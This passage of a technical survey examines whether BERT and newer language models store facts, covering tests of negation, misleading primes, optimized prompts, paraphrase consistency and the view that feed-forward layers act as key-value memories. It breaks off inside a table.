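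The test accuracy of 0.2 is puzzling, because half of the adjectives are correct for any given blank and guessing among them would score 0.5. In their appendix, Kassner and Schütze describe the accuracy as levelling off at around 0.5, "not more than random guessing". A score of 0.2 would be worse than chance, as would happen if the model often completed "x is not [MASK]" with an adjective it had learned from "x is". With either figure, the model had memorized the sentences without learning how "not" works.

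The perfect score after fine-tuning shows that a network like BERT can learn the distinction. Labels may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the task also changed from choosing a word to judging a complete sentence. The artificial language, with a vocabulary of 349 tokens, is also a poor substitute for real English text, where the surrounding sentences often help to explain a negation.

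### Robins, smokers and waitresses

Comparing the probabilities of two chosen words tests negation more clearly than looking at the top answer. Ettinger (2019) did this in *What BERT is not*, using sentences from psychology experiments. A set of 72 simple sentences included "A robin is a [MASK]" and "A robin is not a [MASK]", with "bird" and "tree" as the possible endings. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

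In the original experiment with these sentences, researchers measured an electrical response in people's brains that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually stronger when the word is unexpected. The response to "bird" after "A robin is not a" was weak, as it would be for an expected word. People's early expectations therefore seem to depend on association too, although people who have time to think know that the sentence is false.

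Ettinger also used 16 items from a later experiment, whose designers had sorted them by how natural they would be to say. One of the natural ones was "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. On natural negated sentences, BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability 100% of the time. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very", it again scored 0%. Each of these percentages seems to be based on only about eight sentences. Ettinger attributes the difference to BERT's training text, which probably contains more sentences like the natural ones. Even for the natural sentence about smokers, BERT-large's top five guesses included both "difficult" and "easy", with and without the negation.

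Other results from Ettinger's tests count against the simplest association view, that BERT responds to the words in a sentence but not to their order. One test used pairs such as "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order for 86.4% of the sentences, though the difference exceeded one percentage point for only 43.2%. In another test, the correct word depended on an earlier sentence. Shuffling the words of that sentence cut BERT-large's accuracy from 35.3% to 17.4%. Many of the answers it still got right had a word nearby that gave them away, such as "checkmate" for "chess".

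### A misleading word before the query

Psychologists call it "priming" when one stimulus affects the response to the next. Someone who has just heard "dog" is more likely to say "wolf" when asked to name an animal. Kassner and Schütze tested BERT for a similar effect by putting a wrong answer and a question mark before a query. BERT-large completed "Birds can [MASK]" with "fly", but its top answer for "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" was "talk", with a probability of about 82%.

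They called the added word a misprime and tested four versions. The table shows how far BERT-large's precision fell on 7,034 N-to-1 queries that it had originally answered correctly.

| Version | Added before the query | Example | Fall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A random word | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]." | 22.1 points |
| B | The correct answer for another subject | "Somalia? Munich is located in [MASK]." | 48.3 points |
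| C | A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in [MASK]." | 59.9 points |
| D | The same word as in C, then 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia? This is great. … Munich is located in [MASK]." | 41.2 points |

"Talk? Birds can [MASK]" is an example of version C, because "talk" was BERT's third guess for the original sentence, "Birds can [MASK]". Version A replaces "talk" with a random word, and version B replaces it with something that another subject in the same relation can do. Version D keeps "Talk?" but adds sentences such as "Good to know" and "What a surprise" between it and the query.

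These figures depend heavily on how Kassner and Schütze chose the queries and the misprimes. They used only queries that BERT had answered correctly, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. Any change in wording will make some narrowly correct answers wrong, but this test leaves out any earlier mistakes that the change corrects. In version C, the misprime is also a word to which BERT already gave a high probability, though it had to be at least 30% less probable than the correct answer, which excluded the closest runners-up. The fall of 59.9 points therefore measures the effect of deliberately chosen, likely alternatives on queries BERT had answered correctly. It does not estimate how much ordinary irrelevant text would lower a LAMA score.

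Kassner and Schütze wrote that version C usually lowers BERT's score by more than 60 points. This is true for five of their eight groups of facts, but those five contain only 696 of the 11,165 queries. On Google-RE, BERT lost almost all of its correct answers. On the one-to-one relations it lost only 30.1 points, so it kept about 70% of its correct answers about capitals even with the most tempting misprime. Some other answers also held up, such as "religious" for "Secular? Quran is a [MASK] text".

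Single answers could change sharply. BERT-large correctly gave Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, at 30%, with Kiev second at 20%. Putting "Kiev?" before the prompt raised the probability of Kiev to nearly 100% and cut that of Moscow to about 0.2%. A passage that has just mentioned Kiev is likely to mention it again, so raising its probability helps BERT predict hidden words. But someone who knew Alexine's birthplace would hardly abandon it because of one stray word, so BERT's knowledge was weak, at least in this case.

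### Whether the replies succeed

One reply is that a cloze query does not allow the answer "I don't know", so guessing from the name is sensible when BERT has learned nothing about a person. This is a fair defence of BERT, but it implies that some correct answers on LAMA are guesses, so it does not support the claim that correct answers measure knowledge.

Kassner and Schütze considered using a probability threshold in place of "I don't know". The top answers to negated queries tended to be less probable than those to affirmative ones, but no threshold separated the true affirmative answers from the false negated ones. For example, BERT gave "fly" a higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". The reply that BERT has no way to say "I don't know" also has little force against Ettinger's test, because BERT did not have to give an answer. It only had to assign "tree" a higher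 probability than "bird" after "A robin is not a", and it never did.

Another reply is that negated sentences have too many correct endings. For example, a robin is not a tree or a hammer. Ettinger agreed that this makes it pointless to score BERT's top answer for negated sentences, so she compared two endings instead. The objection weakens the evidence from the rank correlations, but it is a weaker defense of BERT's prediction of "fly" after "Birds cannot", because most verbs would have made a better ending.

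A stronger version of this reply is that BERT was trained to predict what people write, and hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. Where negated statements are probably common, as with smokers who don't find quitting easy, BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. This makes BERT's errors understandable, but it also means accepting much of the association view, since BERT's answers then follow what people tend to write even where that differs from what is true.

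Some of LAMA's creators replied to the mispriming results in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). They added whole passages to LAMA queries, putting the query in one of BERT's two input segments and the passage in the other. Each misleading passage was about a different subject in the same relation, with a different answer. The table gives BERT-large's P@1 averaged over T-REx, Google-RE and SQuAD. The last column shows how often, on T-REx, BERT's next-passage classifier predicted that the passage followed the query.

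| Added passage | P@1 | Judged to follow on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | |
| About a different subject | 30.0 | 14.0% |
| Written by a language model | 29.0 | 97.0% |
| Found by a search program | 42.8 | 89.7% |
| Chosen because it is relevant | 63.6 | 94.5% |

A misleading passage lowered BERT's score by only 0.5 points when it was in a separate segment from the query, but by 12.4 points when Petroni and colleagues joined the two into one segment. They suggested that BERT can ignore unrelated text because it was trained to recognize consecutive passages. RoBERTa did not have this training, and misleading passages lowered its score more than BERT's, even when a separator divided the passage from the query.

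This reply refutes the broad claim that any irrelevant text confuses BERT. It doesn't overturn the mispriming results, because Kassner and Schütze put the misprime in the same segment as the query. The 12.4-point loss agrees with their finding that such text is harmful. Separating the passage from the query also seems to protect BERT only from off-topic passages. BERT's classifier accepted nearly all the machine-written passages, which were often irrelevant or wrong, and they cut its Google-RE score from 10.5 to 5.3.

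The 2020 results also show how much the choice of queries matters. On T-REx, the misleading passages turned 3.7% of all answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. BERT had originally answered 32.3% of the queries correctly. If Petroni and colleagues had kept only those queries, as Kassner and Schütze did, the same passages would have lowered BERT's accuracy by about 11 points instead of half a point.

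### Negation and distraction in newer models

Large models still often repeat an answer when "not" is added to the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the questions from six existing collections covering facts, logical reasoning and images. They looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, so repeating the answer was always a mistake. This avoids the problem with the overlap figures for BERT. The table shows how often six of the models repeated their answer, on average and on PopQA, a collection of factual questions.

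| Model | All collections | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% |

Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might answer as if the "not" were a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a question can be both and still be unnatural. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city, so they had not simply processed the question as nonsense.

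The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. One would expect the reverse from someone who knows that Madrid is the capital and uses that knowledge to rule it out. Yoon and colleagues traced the process inside four of the models and found that after "not", attention heads that normally bring in "Madrid" have less effect, while some feed-forward neurons promote a stock alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid". It can also err when the stock alternative happens to be the correct answer to the original question. Fine-tuning reduced the errors, most effectively when it required larger changes for the answers that the model had been most confident of.

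*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Truong and colleagues that performance on negation did not improve with model size, and sometimes got worse, except in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The three Gemma models in the table are all tuned this way, and they improve with size. Errors with negation can also affect ethical decisions. In a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, described in the same paper, open-source models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and every time when it contained a compound one.

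Words in the context also still influence answers, though they seem to distort answers about well-known facts less. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a sentence or a single word before queries to GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Any word that appeared there, even a random one such as "Promotion", became more probable as an answer, often by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, when the query was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia".

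Most of these words started with very low probabilities, so a large increase did not necessarily change the answer. On questions about capitals, a distracting sentence moved the wrong city from an average rank of about 1,757 to 37.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the correct city's average rank stayed at 1.00. The gap between their scores made the correct city about 47,000 times as probable as the wrong one before the distraction and about 2,200 times as probable after it. On questions about the colour of the inside of a fruit, the correct answer was only about 2.6 times as probable as the distracting one. Because that average margin is so small, distracting sentences probably change some of the model's answers.

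## Whether better prompts uncover facts or supply them

A stray word before a query can make BERT switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, so a better-worded query might produce correct answers that a poor one misses. According to the lower-bound argument, LAMA therefore underestimates BERT's factual knowledge, because it uses only one template per relation. A prompt is the part of a query that stays the same for every subject, such as "was born in". Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found prompts that raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1 to 48.6. The extra correct answers are facts that BERT had already learned, according to the knowledge-base view, but on the association view, a prompt that researchers picked for its high score may only make common answers more likely, whatever the subject.

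### Three ways to find a prompt

DirectX is a Microsoft software library, but BERT completed "DirectX is developed by [MASK]" with "Intel" at 35% and "Microsoft" second at 11%. When "created" replaced "developed", Microsoft came first because Intel's probability fell to 10% while Microsoft's was still 11%. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave this example in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* before searching for better prompts automatically.

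"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" built a collection of prompts called LPAQA. It found Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and used the words between the two as a prompt. For sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris", where the important words come earlier, it used a parser to pick out the phrase that connects the two names. It also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. It then tested up to 40 candidates per relation on about 950 Wikidata facts that LAMA does not contain, and kept the most accurate.

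The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1 to 34.1 and BERT-large from 32.3 to 39.4. Jiang and colleagues then combined several prompts for each relation, scoring each possible answer *y* as

s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(y)

where pᵢ(y) is the probability of *y* with prompt *i*, and the program learns the weights wᵢ from the training facts. This brought BERT-base to 39.6 and BERT-large to 43.9.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt be good English. Each prompt starts as the subject, five or seven placeholder tokens and a blank for the answer. The program takes one placeholder and computes the gradient of the correct answer's log probability with respect to the input vector at that position. The dot product of this gradient with any token's vector estimates how much that token would help. The program tests the tokens with the highest estimates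 on another batch of facts, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

LAMA's template for citizenship, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", scored zero. AutoPrompt replaced it with "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]", which scored about 46%. BERT-base scored 43.3% over all relations with AutoPrompt's prompts, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

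Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, built prompts from vectors instead of tokens. BERT turns every token into a vector anyway, so their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the prompt's vectors directly and leaves BERT's own weights unchanged. A prompt of five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers. For each relation, gradient descent changes them to reduce the average of −log p(correct answer) over 800 training facts. The best version, which starts from the vectors for the words in LAMA's template, scored 48.6, compared with 42.2 for AutoPrompt's released prompts when Zhong and colleagues rescored them.

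All three methods learn from facts about subjects outside the test set, so a prompt cannot store a test fact such as Dante's birthplace. It can still pick up general patterns, such as which answers are common.

### How to score 41.7% with one word

LAMA has 952 facts about the positions athletes play, and in 397 of them the answer is "midfielder". A program that always answers "midfielder" would score 41.7%. The counts below follow from Zhong and colleagues' results for BERT-base.

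| Prompt | Correct out of 397 midfielders | Correct out of 555 others | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| LPAQA | 225 | 1 | 23.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 397 | 0 | 41.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 395 | 24 | 44.0% |
| Always "midfielder" | 397 | 0 | 41.7% |

LAMA's template is "[X] plays in [MASK] position", and Jiang and colleagues gained 23 points by changing "in" to "at". AutoPrompt's version, "[X] played colors skier ↔ defensive [MASK]", multiplied BERT's score by about 80, but BERT got every midfielder right and every other player wrong. These gains provide almost no evidence that BERT had stored players' positions. Only OptiPrompt's 24 correct answers about players who weren't midfielders suggest that the model was using the names.

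Shin and colleagues tried to keep their prompts from supplying answers by banning proper nouns and recorded answers from them, but acknowledged that the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. Even adding one word can have this effect. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time when given "[X] has the position of [MASK]", and 50.9% of the time when given LPAQA's version, "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". Accuracy doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%, although "bishop" is the recorded answer for only 27.3% of those facts.

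Because common answers could inflate scores, Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each object and averaged the results. "Midfielder" then counts no more than a position that only one athlete plays, and always giving the most common answer scores just 2.2%. On this measure, BERT-base's score stayed at 22.8% with the best single prompts and rose to 26.6% with the combined prompts, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 8.5 on ordinary accuracy. Much of the improvement, though not all of it, was therefore limited to the most common answers.

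### What the training facts give away

To find out how much a prompt could learn from its training facts, Zhong and colleagues first made predictions without any language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. A Naive Bayes classifier, which combines how common each answer is with how often it occurs with each word in the subject's name, scored 24.6%, 6.5 points below BERT-base with LAMA's templates. The classifier scored 59.6% when predicting which organization a subject belongs to, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

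They then ran the prompt searches on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which cannot hold any facts. OptiPrompt still scored 19.9%, almost entirely by making the network repeat the most common answer. It scored 50.8% with the real BERT-base on the same slightly reduced test set. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but its results with the trained BERT may still reflect this effect. For six relations, its prompts made the trained BERT produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. A trained network is presumably easier to push toward a common answer such as "midfielder", because it already connects that word with sports words.

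So subtracting the random network's score from BERT's would not give the number of facts BERT knows. Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counts as easy if the Naive Bayes classifier predicts it correctly, or if either of two BERTs does after being partly or fully randomized and then fine-tuned on the training facts. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The last column of the table covers the two relations about capitals.

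| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 68.0 |
| LPAQA, one prompt | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 59.6 |

AutoPrompt gained nearly 27 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones. About one of those 2.4 points came from citizenship. LPAQA's gain on hard facts came entirely from citizenship and religion, and its average over the other 39 relations fell slightly. In both of these relations, LAMA's template needs an adjective, but the recorded answer is a noun. LPAQA's "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]" corrects the grammar, and accuracy on the hard citizenship facts rises from zero to 31.9%. Such cases support the lower-bound argument, but they seem to be uncommon.

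OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is the best evidence that a trained prompt can bring out knowledge BERT already had. For example, BERT placed the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup's workplace in London with LAMA's template, but correctly answered Oslo with OptiPrompt. However, BERT might have predicted Oslo from a Norwegian-sounding name. Zhong and colleagues also warn that the training facts may contain subtler patterns that make some hard facts predictable. LAMA-UHN doesn't settle the question either, because its answers are still unevenly distributed, and always giving the most common one scores 23.8%, more than BERT-base with LAMA's templates (21.8%).

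Capitals are a useful test because the training facts offer almost no help there, and Naive Bayes scores only 0.3%. All three methods did worse than LAMA's templates on capitals, although one might expect searching for prompts to help if it mainly uncovered facts. Zhong and colleagues suggest another explanation: very few prompts work well for capitals, and a search is unlikely to find them.

*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, leaves the question open. Optimized prompts might work better because they resemble BERT's training text more closely, which would support the lower-bound argument. Alternatively, they might work better because they fit the distribution of answers in the test.

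### Leaving out the subject

Nobody trained LAMA's original templates on facts, so these controls don't cast doubt on BERT's original score. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that this score also depends heavily on the prompt. They replaced the subject with a second blank, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded BERT-large's probabilities for the answer, in this case the birthplace. For more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of answers that BERT gave when the prompts included the subjects.

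The WIKI-UNI dataset has the same 41 relations as T-REx, but every object of a relation appears equally often. The distribution of BERT's answers hardly differed between the two datasets.

| | T-REx | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common recorded answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT-large's P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

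Cao and colleagues describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. They concluded that LAMA scores measure how well a prompt fits the distribution of answers. That goes too far, because the most common answer covers only 1.7% of the facts in WIKI-UNI and BERT scored nearly ten times that, so the subject must matter a good deal. Part of the drop on WIKI-UNI may also come from harder questions. Giving every object equal weight increases the share of rare ones, so a person who knew only famous facts would also do worse.

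Their comparison of prompts is more damaging to the claim that a higher score reveals more knowledge. They measured how far the distribution from a prompt without a subject was from the distribution of recorded answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), with the sum running over the words.

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. LAMA's templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.4, LPAQA's mined prompts had 10.40 and scored 39.5, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and scored 40.4. Three averages can't show that the better fit caused the higher scores, but the results for some of the prompts are hard to explain any other way. When the question was where a person worked, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 40.3% after "was born in" replaced "used to work in", even though the new prompt asks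 for a birthplace.

Cao and colleagues also tested putting completed examples before the query, which Adolphs and colleagues had presented as a way to retrieve facts that bare templates miss. With ten random examples, none of which contained the answer, BERT-large's score rose from 30.4 to 36.2. But among candidates of the right type, such as cities for a question about a city, the correct answer moved up for 33% of the queries, moved down for 31% and did not move for the rest. The examples had helped BERT identify the type of answer required, but not the correct answer within that type.

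Cao and colleagues count this against the knowledge-base view, but it can also support the lower-bound argument. If the examples indicate only that the answer is a country, BERT must choose the right country using information already in its weights. For citizenship, the examples raised accuracy by 43 points, and every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed from the wrong type to the right one. BERT had probably ranked many of the correct countries above other countries even without the examples. That ranking could come from associations between names and countries, so it does not show that BERT knew the facts in the stricter sense.

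Adding a retrieved passage to the prompt is a clearer case of supplying an answer. BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the passage contained the answer and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% when it did not.

### Asking the same question in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT gives the same answer when a query is reworded, as someone who knew the fact would. Their ParaRel dataset has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. They took some templates from LAMA, LPAQA and Wikipedia and wrote the others themselves. Graduate students checked a sample of template pairs and agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

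A relation with *n* templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of templates. For each fact, consistency is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same top answer, right or wrong:

consistency = agreeing pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

For example, BERT-large named Nissan as the maker of the car Nissan Livina Geniss with the template "is produced by", but Renault with "is created by" and ", created by". Only one of the three pairs of templates gives matching answers, so the consistency is 33%. Elazar and colleagues averaged such results over 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct object. They restricted the models' answers to the recorded objects of each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA, so the accuracy figures below are higher than the P@1 scores on T-REx.

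| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Correct with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

A consistency of 61.1% can occur even when most templates give the same answer. If seven out of nine templates give one answer and the other two give another, 22 of the 36 pairs agree, which is 61.1%. BERT-large's consistency ranged from 44% for a company's owner to 92% for "capital of". It was 65.2% for facts that the model got right with at least one template and 48.1% for the rest.

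The last column is closer to the ordinary meaning of knowing, and BERT-large does much worse on it than on accuracy with one template. But the test is severe, because one awkward template out of nine is enough to fail a fact. BERT-large correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to [MASK]" with Madagascar. People mostly write "native to" about plants and animals, many of which come from Madagascar. The wording probably influenced the answer more than the name did, as the association view would predict, but "native to" is also a poor paraphrase of "was born in".

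As the top row shows, consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a program that gives everyone the same birthplace is perfectly consistent. BERT also gave consistent wrong answers, naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger with all three templates that Elazar and colleagues show.

They tried to train BERT-base to be more consistent. For each pair of templates, they added a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, taken in both directions. This rewards agreement without indicating which answer is correct. To keep BERT from forgetting what it had learned, they continued its ordinary masked-word training on sentences made from the templates. They trained on only three relations and tested on 25 others.

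Consistency on the new relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts that BERT got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Masked-word training alone raised consistency to 60.9%, about half of the full gain. With only the consistency penalty, BERT reached 80.8% consistency, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. The full method did not improve BERT's answers to paraphrased reading-comprehension questions, so what BERT learned seems to have been fairly narrow.

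Consistency also depends on the language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used machine translation to extend ParaRel to 45 other languages. Two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in the other languages.

### Paraphrases and larger models

More training text does not always make a model more consistent. Elazar and colleagues tested a series of RoBERTa models trained on one million to one billion words, and accuracy rose at every step. But consistency fell from 37.1% with one million words to 29.8% with ten million, then rose to 31.5% with 100 million and 50.6% with one billion. The smallest model got very few facts right, and may have been more consistent than the next two only because it varied its answers less. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*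 (2024) fine-tuned the same series on reasoning problems and found that consistency and accuracy both rose steadily with more training text.

Larger causal models seem to handle reworded facts better, as the Llama 2 models did when Wiland and colleagues reworded a template about capitals. That result covers only one relation, and prompt wording still affects large models on other tasks. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks, including summarization and dialogue, using hundreds of thousands of reworded prompts. Some types of rewording, such as changing the forms of words, significantly improved the performance of many of the models. Most of these tasks don't involve recalling facts, so the gains don't show how often rewording a prompt changes a large model's answer about a birthplace.

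### An experiment with invented people

Supporters of the knowledge-base view can still argue that some templates hide answers BERT could otherwise give, and that BERT does far better than always guessing the same answer, even when all answers are equally common. They can no longer count every increase in the LAMA score as a newly discovered fact. The association view explains why so much of the gain comes from predictable answers and why BERT's answers change with the wording. But BERT may still have learned many facts about particular subjects. Its score on capitals suggests that it has, and none of the controls rule this out.

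The main obstacle is that nobody controlled what was in BERT's training data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) approaches this problem by linking a model's predictions causally to properties of its training data. A more direct test would be to train a new model on ordinary text mixed with passages about thousands of invented people, whose names give no hint of where they come from. Each person's passages would mention two cities equally often. For half of the people, the passages would give one city as the birthplace and the other as the place of death. For the rest, they would mention both cities without linking either to the person's birth or death. Overall, every city would be given as a birthplace equally often.

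Researchers could then train a birthplace prompt on some of the people and test it on others. Favouring a common answer would not help, because all birthplaces would be equally common. A model that had learned only which names and cities go together would choose the birthplace over the other city about half the time, even for people whose birthplace the text had stated. A model that did better than that for those people would also have learned the relation. If the trained prompt raised the model's accuracy for them but not for people whose birthplace the text had not stated, the prompt would have uncovered facts that the original wording had missed.

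## The view that feed-forward layers are key-value memories

An experiment with invented people could show that a model had learned a fact, but not where the network stored it. According to the memory view, the feed-forward layers store facts. In the best-known version of this view, Geva and colleagues proposed that each neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights favour the words that usually follow it.

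### The algebra of a neural memory

A neural memory, a design from 2015, is a list of keys with a value attached to each. Given an input *x*, it takes the dot product of *x* with every key, applies a softmax to the results and uses them as weights for the values:

MN(x) = softmax(xK^T)V

Attention works the same way, except that it computes its keys and values from the sentence. The formula for a feed-forward layer, FF(x) = f(xK^T)V, differs from the memory's only in using a function *f* instead of a softmax. In the original transformer, *f* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

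Softmax gives the memories positive weights that add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others, and the output is a weighted average of the values. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron's activation depends only on the input and that neuron's own key. Hundreds of neurons can therefore be strongly active at once, or none at all, and the output is a weighted sum that can be much larger than any single value.

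A small example layer has three neurons and vectors of two numbers. The input is (1, 1) and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the dot products are 1, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into activations of 1, 1 and 0. If the first two values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is their sum, (1, 1), whatever the third value is. The example's vocabulary has three words, whose output vectors appear in the table. A vector's score for each word is its dot product with that word's output vector.

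| | London (2, −1) | the (−1, 2) | Dublin (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value, (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second value, (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the layer, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top token is "London" for the first value and "the" for the second, but "Dublin" for their sum. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would not have predicted this answer.

With a softmax, the three weights would be about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third memory would contribute a little even though its key points away from the input. If its value were (10, 0), this contribution would change the answer to "London". *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes ReLU's removal of such poor matches as an advantage because it reduces interference during retrieval. BERT's smoother function would give the third neuron an activation of about −0.16, so the layer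 would subtract a little of its value.

Geva and colleagues were not the first to notice the resemblance. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to an appendix in an early version of "Attention Is All You Need". They also show that a similar description fits any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example *t* changes the layer's weight matrix by an amount that depends on the input x_t and an error signal e_t. Added up over training, these changes give

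Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (x_t·x) e_t

where W₀ is the matrix before training. The layer therefore behaves like a memory whose keys are all its past inputs and whose values are the error signals. (ROME, a later method for rewriting facts, also treats a weight matrix as a linear associative memory.)

Irie and colleagues recorded the inputs while training a small language model, then gave it a passage about a warship, beginning "Her principal role". The most similar recorded inputs came from articles about other warships, in sentences such as "Her main battery guns were replaced". They also applied the same description to a network that classified pictures of handwritten digits. After further training on pictures of clothes, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, although under this description every digit was still in memory. We can therefore infer little from the algebra about whether a layer holds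 facts, or whether the network can retrieve what it holds.

### Transformers without feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers resemble attention so closely, attention might be able to replace them. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* by building transformers without feed-forward layers. They gave every attention head extra keys and values, called persistent vectors, which are learned in training and stay the same for every text. The head applies one softmax to both the context words and the persistent vectors. The researchers intended these vectors to hold general knowledge that doesn't depend on the context.

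The largest model had 36 layers with 2,048 persistent vectors each. It scored 0.98 bits per character (the average of −log₂ p(correct character)) at predicting Wikipedia text character by character. A comparable transformer with feed-forward layers got the same score with 209 million parameters, while the persistent-vector model had 114 million. On a similar test, the persistent-vector model scored 1.08, slightly worse than that transformer's 1.07. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it beat an ordinary transformer of about the same size. However, only the persistent-vector model could adjust how far back each attention head reached, so the persistent vectors may not account for the whole gain.

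Removing the persistent vectors made the predictions much worse, even though the attention matrices still had 38 million parameters. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also kept the feed-forward layers separate and only replaced ReLU with a softmax. This worked less well than merging the layers with attention, so the softmax alone does not explain the good results. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer* (2023), Shen, Guo and colleagues later found that adding layer normalization to the softmax version made the two functions equivalent, and that ReLU did better when the memory had many values.

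These experiments show that a model can work well with an explicit memory in place of its feed-forward layers. But as Geva and colleagues pointed out, they reveal little about what ordinary feed-forward layers do. If those layers are memories, researchers still have to find out what they store.

### What activates a key

Geva and colleagues examined a causal language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on the 100 million words of WikiText-103. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 in total. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, ran the model on every sentence in the training text, and recorded each sampled neuron's activation on every prefix, which is the beginning of a sentence up to a given word. "I love dogs" has three prefixes, "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most.

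Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if the prefixes shared wording, such as a repeated final word, and "semantic" if they shared a topic or meaning. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. The table gives some examples.

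| Layer | Pattern | Type | One of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
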